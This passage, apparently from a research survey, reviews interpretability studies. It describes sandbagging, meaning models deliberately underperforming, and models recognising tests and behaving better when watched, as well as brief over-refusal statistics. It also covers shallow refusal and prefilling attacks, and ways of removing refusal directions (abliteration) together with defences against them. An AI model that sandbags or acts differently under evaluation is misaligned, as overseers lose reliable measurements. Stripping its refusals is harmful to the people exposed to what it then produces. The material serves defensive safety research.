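Targeted edits can show where sandbagging happens, unlike random noise. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that rewarded either correct or incorrect answers. They linked attention heads whose outputs varied together from question to question and divided the heads into groups. When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group.

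Removing the heads that lost the most links, only at the last token of the prompt, recovered some of the hidden accuracy on MMLU. It recovered more than the average of 20 random sets in all 16 comparisons, including those with sets matched by layer or by number of links. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because they come from four models and four ways of forming the groups.

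Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found that the answer depends on how a model came to sandbag. They took the direction $v$ that separates a model's average activations when it answers honestly from those when it sandbags. At a single layer, they then moved the activation $h$ to its usual honest value $t$ along that direction:

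$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the value along $v$ is −3 during sandbagging and 2 during honest answers, the edit adds 5. The edit resembles removing the refusal direction, except that it sets the value to its normal level instead of to zero.

The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs with models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and recovered a median of 96% of the lost accuracy. Tan and colleagues explain that early layers write the signal to sandbag and a later layer reads it, so an edit must fall between the two. An earlier edit is overwritten, and a later one comes after the answer is already determined. They gave a fourth kind of model extra training that altered the whole activation across a band of layers whenever the password was missing, and no single-layer edit worked on it. The same behaviour in the same three base models could therefore depend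 on one direction or on changes spread across many layers.

### Suppressing signs of being tested

A model might also behave better because it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. The paper also cites Hua and colleagues, who changed a model's activations so that it acted more as it would in ordinary use.

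*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies that method to Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing the direction for test awareness barely changed the model's self-preservation score. Strengthening the direction lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the rate of words signalling awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. Awareness of a test can thus make this model look safer. The suppression result is less informative, because the model showed little awareness to begin with.

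It is also unclear how specific such directions are. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening sycophancy-related features in GPT-OSS-20B raised test awareness about as much as strengthening scheming-related features. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

### How the evidence compares with that for refusal

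Most refusal experiments remove the safeguard and see whether harmful answers appear, whereas most honesty experiments remove the dishonest behaviour and find that correct answers return. The honesty results are good evidence that lying or sandbagging needs extra computation, but little evidence of where honesty is located. A model may need no special parts to be honest if it gives the most probable correct answer by default. Of the studies above, only *Truth Neurons* tries to remove truthfulness, and its results are hard to distinguish from a loss of knowledge.

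The controls are uneven too. The deception heads had a larger effect than random heads in several situations, and the sandbagging heads did on MMLU. The 12 lying heads had the most dramatic effect, but the evidence comes from one kind of question, and they were not compared with a random set of the same size. For refusal, by contrast, Arditi and colleagues found a direction with a large effect in 13 models, and several other teams have reproduced it.

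No one has yet shown a double dissociation between the kinds of honesty, but it could be tested in Llama-3.1-8B, where both the lying heads and the clearest set of truth neurons were found. If lying on request and choosing correct answers depend on different parts of the model, removing the 12 heads should leave TruthfulQA scores intact, and removing the 37 neurons should leave the model able to tell, on request, a lie it would not otherwise tell. The second test would need questions that the damaged model still answers correctly, because a model that no longer has the right answer cannot lie about it.

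## Does training determine whether safety is concentrated or spread out?

Tan and colleagues could undo sandbagging with an edit at one layer in some cases but not others, depending on how the model had learned it. Refusal may also be concentrated because of how developers train it. Two earlier results suggest this. Harmful writing in OLMo-3 became much easier to separate from other abilities at the DPO stage, and base and chat models share few of the neurons that respond most to harmful requests.

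Pretraining, however, seems to supply a direction that can produce refusal, and later training changes how much the model relies on it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), adding a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to a fine-tuned version made it refuse 85% of inputs. The same direction worked less well in Meta's own chat model.

### The first few tokens of a reply

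Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, which they call *shallow alignment*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team forced two base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an opening, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening likely.

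To see whether chat models had taken this shortcut, the team wrote out a harmful answer to each request and compared the chat and base models' predictions at every token. If $p_k(v)$ is the chat model's probability that token $v$ comes next at position $k$, and $q_k(v)$ is the base model's, the difference is the KL divergence

$$D_k = \sum_v p_k(v)\,\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. With five tokens of the harmful answer already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%.

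The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so it can't penalize harmful openings if the model always starts by refusing.

Different training data can extend safety beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, often placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The rate of harmful replies after a forced start fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training in stages. At tokens 20 to 100, this training suppressed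 harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

The team also tried penalizing changes in the model's predictions for the first five output tokens during later fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 4.6% of harmful requests with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores had given no such protection, even when the fine-tuning examples were harmless. Keeping the model's early outputs stable may therefore matter more than keeping particular weights fixed. But the penalty also stops the model from learning how the harmful examples begin, so some of the protection comes from learning less of the training data.

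"Shallow" in shallow alignment refers to positions in a reply, not layers in the network, so a shallowly aligned model could still use every layer to choose its first word. It may also still recognize harm later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the markers that normally precede a reply and re-inserting them at later points in the text. The activations at those markers clearly indicated that the content was harmful, much more so than the activations at the words the model was writing.

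### Refusal as a narrow behaviour

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals are easy to lose because they differ from the rest of what a model writes. They compared replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

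The team then trained a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or with a safe reply written for that request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated them on new harmful requests. It never matched the written replies as closely. This is partly because the measure counts overlap with a target text, so a memorized sentence can match exactly, while a good reply to a new request may score lower because it is worded differently.

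A second test measured the size of the gradient that each kind of answer produces in the model's final output matrix. The gradient was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for a reply written for the request. Training on fixed refusals therefore pushes the model to change much more than training on replies written for the request. But the test used only four prompts, and a chat model wrote those replies, so they would probably be easy for a related model to predict.

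In the most direct test of forgetting, researchers trained base models on harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. In the table, "natural" replies explain why the particular request is harmful.

| Model | Safe replies used in training | Harmful replies after safety training (%) | Harmful replies after further training (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
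| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A chat model's usual replies | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | A chat model's usual replies | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | A chat model's usual replies | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 |
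| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |

Natural replies gave the safest model at both stages in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models also retain natural replies better, but only in Llama did these replies lead to the smallest increase. In Qwen, the increase was larger than with fixed refusals. Much of the final advantage therefore comes from a safer starting point. The experiment also compares kinds of safe reply with each other, so it doesn't show that models lose refusal faster than other skills.

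### From repeated openings to a single direction

Repetitive refusals may also explain why one direction can control refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the gradient for the first token of a refusal. If $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$, $p_v$ the model's probability for it, and $r$ the token that the training example uses, then the gradient at the final activation is

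$$g = -w_r + \sum_v p_v\, w_v$$

Training pushes the activation towards $w_r$. This vector is the same for all harmful requests if every refusal begins with "I", but differs between requests if their refusals begin with different words.

Labunets measures this spread by the *stable rank* of a matrix $M$ whose rows are the examples:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

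The stable rank is the total squared strength of all directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest one, so it equals 1 when every example lies along a single line. For a table that records only which opening each refusal uses, it is one divided by the share of the most common opening. Four equally common openings give a stable rank of 4, but if one opening makes up 80% of the refusals, the stable rank is 1.25.

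In the chat version of OLMo-2-1B, the refusal signal had a stable rank between about 1 and 3, close to the stable rank of the changes that a training step on refusals would produce. The strongest direction of those changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 at the middle layer used to compute the refusal direction.

Labunets changed the variety directly by training versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave the refusal signal a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction then reduced refusal less.

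This is good evidence that training data can affect how concentrated refusal is, though it comes from one small model and artificial refusals. The test also removed only one direction, and a signal spread over four directions might survive that but disappear if all four were removed.

### Three training methods compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* varies the training method instead of the wording, using three methods on three base models. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning uses safety examples that first explain why the request is safe or harmful. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the better of two answers while making it more likely relative to the worse one.

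They used activation patching to estimate how much individual MLPs and attention heads contributed to refusal. The table shows these estimates alongside the models' behaviour.

| Model | Training | Compliance, jailbreak prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Largest effects on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8 | 59.6 | One attention head, which suppresses it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 | One late MLP, which promotes it |
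| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 | Spread over MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2 | 36.0 | Similar in all tested components |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6 | 0.8 | MLPs, some promoting and some suppressing |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 31.6 | Similar in all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3 | 62.4 | MLPs |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6 | 24.0 | One MLP, which suppresses it |
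| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 32.0 | MLPs |

In Llama alone, the main effect moved from attention to MLPs and then became more diffuse. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every method. Even in Llama, the leading attention head worked against refusal. Its effect weakened from −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO, so part of the shift came from weaker opposition to refusal.

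In all three models, though, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Training therefore changes how refusal works, but the result also depends on the model.

A diffuse pattern did not guarantee safety. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect evenly over the tested components, yet the model complied with 44.2% of jailbreak prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 3.4% after ORPO. The researchers patched only the top-ranked layers and heads in detail, so "diffuse" describes only those few components. When they resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was unstable only in these two Gemma models, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. ORPO also used a different set of prompts (11,179, compared with 20,000 for the other methods), so the training method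 was not the only difference.

### How can there be critical weights but no safety subspace?

If safety training had a separate place in the weights, developers could protect it there while changing everything else. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests this idea in five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from the chat model's and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions of largest change. They then fine-tuned the chat model on either maths problems or harmful answers. If $T$ is the resulting change in a weight matrix and $P$ projects onto the directions found earlier, the share of the change that lies in this subspace is

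$$\frac{\lVert PT\rVert_F^2}{\lVert T\rVert_F^2}$$

The subspace contained about the same share of the change from harmful training as of the change from maths training, whereas a safety subspace should contain more of the harmful change. Keeping only the part of $T$ inside the subspace produced better maths performance after maths training, and more harmful behaviour after harmful training, than keeping an equal part along random directions. Any change in the subspace's directions seems to have a large effect.

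The team also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the change inside the subspace reduced both harmful replies and maths accuracy. The main directions of change from harmful training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from the original safety training.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who disabled refusal by removing a few percent of the weights, because a small set of weights need not lie in a small subspace. For example, only 0.02% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix are non-zero, yet the matrix acts equally strongly in all 4,096 directions, so a search for its few strongest directions would find none that stand out.

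The two methods also use different selection criteria. The subspace contains the largest changes from training, regardless of their effect. Wei and colleagues chose ranks by their effect on refusals and kept those that ordinary answers need. When they didn't keep those ranks, the removal ruined the model's other abilities, which agrees with the subspace result. Their success in removing the selected ranks shows that a direction can matter for refusal without being among the largest changes.

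The study also compared activations, using the directions in which they are strongest. Activations for harmful prompts from two datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations for maths prompts. But a direction can control behaviour even if it makes up little of the total activation, as the refusal direction can, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The study therefore gives good evidence against building defences on the dominant directions, but it does not rule out every safety-specific subspace.

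### Training refusal to survive damage

Several teams have tried to make refusal harder to remove by changing what it depends on. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 *extended refusals*, which give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse, and then explain why. The table shows the effect of removing each model's refusal direction.

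| Model | Refusal after removal: original, extended (%) | MMLU before removal: original, extended (%) | MMLU after removal: original, extended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7, 92.7 | 47.5, 46.4 | 46.8, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1, 90.9 | 65.6, 65.0 | 64.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6, 96.7 | 60.9, 59.6 | 59.6, 54.4 |

The defence lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. In two of the models, removing the direction now also damaged general knowledge, as one would expect if refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. But the comparison models received no extra safety training. A version trained on the same harmful requests with short refusals would show how much the longer format matters.

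The team's explanation is that extended refusals keep harmful and harmless requests further apart in the activations after the direction is removed. This explanation doesn't hold for Llama-2, where the distance after removal was smaller in the defended model (61.0) than in the original (83.3), even though the defended model refused far more often.

Other methods damage the model during training so that it has to learn to refuse despite the damage. Huang and colleagues switched off random attention heads during training, and the trained models withstood the removal of their most important heads better than before. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes removing the refusal direction at random during training.

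Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, went further by repeating the process ten times. In each round they searched for a new refusal direction, removed it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. With the directions found so far spanned by the columns of $Q$, which have length one and are at right angles, the model had to work with

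$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

Removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B after training raised its compliance with harmful requests only from 0 to 1%. In a version trained with only the newest direction removed each time, compliance rose to 97%.

Coalson and Hong conclude that the model has several independent ways to refuse. Some of the directions did induce refusal when added one at a time, and five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But five directions reduced it below 80% in the version that failed, too. The model also went through its last round of training with all ten directions removed, so it must have learned to refuse by some other means, and that alone could explain the 1%. The experiment shows that refusal no longer depends on those ten directions, but not how many mechanisms have replaced them.

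Average compliance across six kinds of jailbreak ranged from 10.9% to 47.5% in the five original models and from 0.5% to 4.6% after training. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than one point. The effect on over-refusal varied more. The share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell from 98% to 92% in Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B and from 72% to 46% in Llama-2-7B, but rose slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. The training data included the other 200 XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on requests less like the training data.

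Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides the refusal signal instead of spreading it. This method edits the weights once, without further training. If the rows of $R$ are the main refusal directions in a layer's output and the rows of $A$ are small random vectors, the edited matrix is

$$\widetilde{W} = W + (A - R)^\top R\, W$$

The edit replaces output along the refusal directions with random "aliases". Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the aliases roughly as they did to the original signal. The model can still refuse, but the signal is harder to find by comparing average activations.

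With the measured refusal direction removed, the edited Llama-3-8B scored 7.8 on tendency to refuse, and the unedited model scored 5.7. The edited Gemma-2-9B scored −1.3, and the unedited model scored −16.0. These scores are not percentages, so they don't show how many harmful requests the models would still refuse. The edit did little harm to Llama's performance, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 56.2% to 33.6%.

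An edited model can therefore keep refusing after the experimenter removes its measured refusal direction, even if refusal is not any more distributed, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong direction.

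## When does an ablation give a wrong answer about location?

Truong hid the refusal signal, but ablation can mislead even when nobody has done this. Removing an important part may have little effect because the rest of the network makes up for its loss. A part may also look essential only because removing it disrupts the rest of the network.

### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then raised the score of the model's preferred word more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network,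 these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Earlier researchers had suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. But this model was trained without dropout, so something else must produce the effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured each head's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next word, ignoring anything later layers do with it. They compared this with how far the score falls when the head's output is replaced. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the direct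 effect.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to a rescaling step. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it scales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. By their rough estimate, this explains up to about 30% of self-repair. They also found late neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

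They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. They also thought self-repair did limited harm to searches for circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their measured effect shrinks. A search could still wrongly include or leave out borderline components.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of self-repair follows a single rule. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They then measured the gap between the models' scores for words giving the right verdict and words giving the wrong one.

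Giving one neuron in Llama, or two in each of the other models, the activations they had on the partner statement shrank the gap by 52.7–56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the verdict, but a swap reverses a signal as well as removing it. Swapping every activation in the model would fully reverse the gap, a change of 200%. On that scale, the neurons account for about 26–28%, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

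The swap is one point on a scale that also includes ordinary ablations. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, the midpoint and contrast are

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

and replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a *dose* of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. If the activations are 2 and −4, the midpoint is −1 and the contrast is −6.

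| New activation | Dose | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 0 | 1/3 | One third remains |
| −1 | 0 | Removed |
| −4 | −1 | Reversed |

Setting the activation to zero therefore leaves part of the signal in place. If the activations are instead 3 and 5, zeroing the first does the opposite of what the experimenter intends, because it moves the activation further from the partner's value and gives a dose of 4. Replacing activations with their average gives a dose near zero for a typical pair, but not for every pair. All these methods give each prompt a different dose, which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

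Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units later in the network contributed to the verdict at each dose. These units were neurons and other fixed directions along which heads and MLPs write. For a unit $r$, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the main neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. We call the unit a *relay* if $\gamma_r$ is positive, because it passes the signal on, and a *counterweight* if $\gamma_r$ is negative, because it counteracts the signal.

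Suppose a counterweight has $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. It contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. On the dose account, the unit responds to the signal in the same way throughout, and the ablation only removes the signal. Someone who measured only these two points might think that the unit had changed how it responds to compensate for the damage.

Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven hardly responded and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). The slopes tended to be steeper in units whose input weights lined up better with the main neurons' output, which supports the claim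 that the coupling exists before any ablation.

The half doses are a weak test because they lie between the fitted points, where many smooth curves would look nearly straight. The response levels off beyond −1, and some ordinary ablations fall in that range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays elsewhere. But the law carried over to a different task in an older model, GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

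Nobody has yet shown that refusal works this way. The dormant features that Prakash and colleagues saw become active in Llama might be counterweights or true backups. Measuring them at several ablation strengths would help distinguish the two, because a counterweight should respond gradually, while a backup should stay off until the signal is nearly gone.

A small ablation effect is ambiguous evidence about where a behaviour is located. The ablated part may do little, or it may have a large effect that other parts of the model normally cancel.

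### Redundant parts

A behaviour can also survive an ablation without any other part changing what it does. Suppose parts A and B both detect harmful requests. The table compares a model that refuses if either part detects one with a model that refuses only if both do.

| Removed | Refuses, if either part is enough | Refuses, if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | No |
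| B | Yes | No |
| A and B | No | No |

In the first model, each part has a necessity score of 0 when removed alone, but the pair has a score of 1. An experimenter who stopped after the single removals would conclude that neither part is involved in refusal.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Researchers therefore often search greedily, as Huan and colleagues did for the lying heads. A greedy search can miss A and B because removing either one alone has no effect.

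Activation patching from a harmful request into a harmless one can find components that single ablations miss. In the first model, patching in either A or B is enough to cause a refusal, so the test finds both. In the second model, a refusal requires both A and B, so patching them in one at a time finds neither, whereas single ablations find both. The two tests are therefore worth running together.

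Frank found that removing the "gate" head alone in Phi-4-mini barely affected refusal, but removing ten heads stopped most of it. This could reflect redundancy, or many small contributions that add up. In Orgad and colleagues' Llama model, refusal seems to depend on both of two nearly separate sets of weights. Removing either set was enough to suppress refusal, so neither can be a full backup for the other.

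### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An ablation has to put something in place of the missing activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices.

| Ablation | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | May lie far outside the part's normal range |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | May be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | The value from another prompt, chosen at random | Brings in information about the other prompt |
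| Counterfactual | The value from a matched prompt | Reverses the signal and depends on a good match |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | May hide a part's importance |

Zero is often a poor value to substitute for a neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is always about 5, whatever the request. It carries no information about harm, but later layers have adapted to that constant input, and setting it to zero may disrupt all of them. Mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation, would change almost nothing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to be kept to maintain performance when the discarded ones were set to zero than when they were mean-ablated. Zeroing can therefore make a behaviour look spread across more components than it is.

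Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing also has the strongest effect on the rescaling step. In one small model, zeroing a head could even raise the score of the correct word that the head had been supporting. They advise against zero ablation for this reason.

Replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value on another prompt, also has problems. If a neuron's activation is 10 on half of all prompts and −10 on the rest, its mean is zero, a value the neuron never takes. A value resampled from another prompt is one the model does produce, but perhaps never together with its other activations on the current prompt. The results also vary with the prompt that supplies the value, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements each time.

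Most experiments on refusal set what they ablate to zero, whether they prune weights or remove the refusal direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation along that direction was 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Removing the direction sets the activation to zero, which takes the harmful average past the harmless one, to a dose of −1.56. The example is invented and real models will differ, but it shows that removing a direction doesn't necessarily make a harmful request look like an ordinary harmless one.

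### Would random damage do the same?

Some behaviours weaken under almost any disturbance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that random noise in a model's weights or activations can substantially weaken refusal. They also found that the layers most sensitive to noise were not the ones that SNIP and Wanda rank highest. According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, adding a random direction to the activations can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. If an ablation lowers refusal by ten points, the experimenter therefore needs to know how much a random change of equal size would have lowered it.

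A random ablation can remove as many directions as a refusal ablation but much less of the activation. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their refusal rates did not change. In the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised compliance from 0.22 to 0.45. The result for the larger models is only weak evidence that refusal is not generally fragile, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only about a quarter of one percent of an activation's squared length. The refusal direction probably contains much more on harmful requests.

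A direction with a known meaning may be a fairer comparison than a random one. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studies refusals of politically sensitive questions, removed directions for sentiment and formality as well as a random direction to test whether the effect of ablation was specific to politics.

Experimenters can also vary the strength of the change. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions, applied at increasing strength, produced no clear change in how often a model declined to answer, unlike the direction being tested. This is better evidence that orientation matters, though it comes from a single run.

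Some safety behaviour may also appear fragile because an intervention happened to damage it specifically. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how steering six models towards unrelated traits affects refusal. The change in compliance correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. A vector that unintentionally weakens refusal is therefore not always evidence that any disturbance would have done the same.

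A control should include several random directions, because one may be unusual. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) uses ten to test how models judge whether a reply is their own when someone else may have written its opening. Qwen3-14B answered yes for 83.9% of ordinary replies and 42.1% of those with a planted opening. Removing the refusal direction changed these rates to 74.1% and 73.6%. This does not by itself show that the model uses the refusal direction to recognize planted text, because removing random directions also closed the gap, by making the model answer yes for most replies of both kinds (84.8% and 87.6%). In four other models, removing the refusal direction narrowed the gap more than removing any of the ten random directions did.

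### Parts that every task needs

Removing a component can do more damage than removing a random one, even if the component has no special connection to the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, it identified the attention heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effects. On most tasks, removing these did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type.

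However, removing the components chosen for a different task did almost as much damage. The average difference was only 0.7 points of accuracy with one method of estimating effects and 5.4 with another. The sets chosen for different tasks shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs.

Neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the selected neurons mostly changed from one example of a task to the next. Neurons selected in at least half the examples made up about 4% of a typical example's set, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and MLPs.

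Whether a behaviour looks localized can depend on the size of the parts. Results for whole heads and MLPs are stable but may apply to every task, while results for neurons are specific but may apply to only a few prompts. The selection method also matters. The two methods selected quite different components for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the sets that one method selected for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56).

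Li and Subramani did not test refusal, and they note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions. But a study that locates refusal in a few layers, and compares them only with random layers, could have found layers that the model needs for every task. Utility tests reduce this risk. Removing the layers that matter most for another task and checking whether the model still refuses would reduce it further.

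### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a correct answer about location may not show where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly. One such fact might be that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

They first located each fact by *causal tracing*. This adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The more of the answer's probability returns, the more information those layers carry. They then edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model state a chosen falsehood instead.

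A layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well edits to that layer worked, although the two should rise together if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. Knowing which layer had been edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

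The edits were over 96% successful on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. They reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of by tracing.

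They suggest this happens because information about a fact builds up over many layers, and a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit may therefore change the answer at almost any layer, including those where tracing does not find the information.

When Lee and colleagues froze the layers where fine-tuning had damaged refusal, further training damaged it in other layers. So if refusal can be switched off at some layer, that is weak evidence that the model normally computes it there. Even a correct map of the refusal mechanism may not show developers which weights to protect.

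### Statistical tests for circuits

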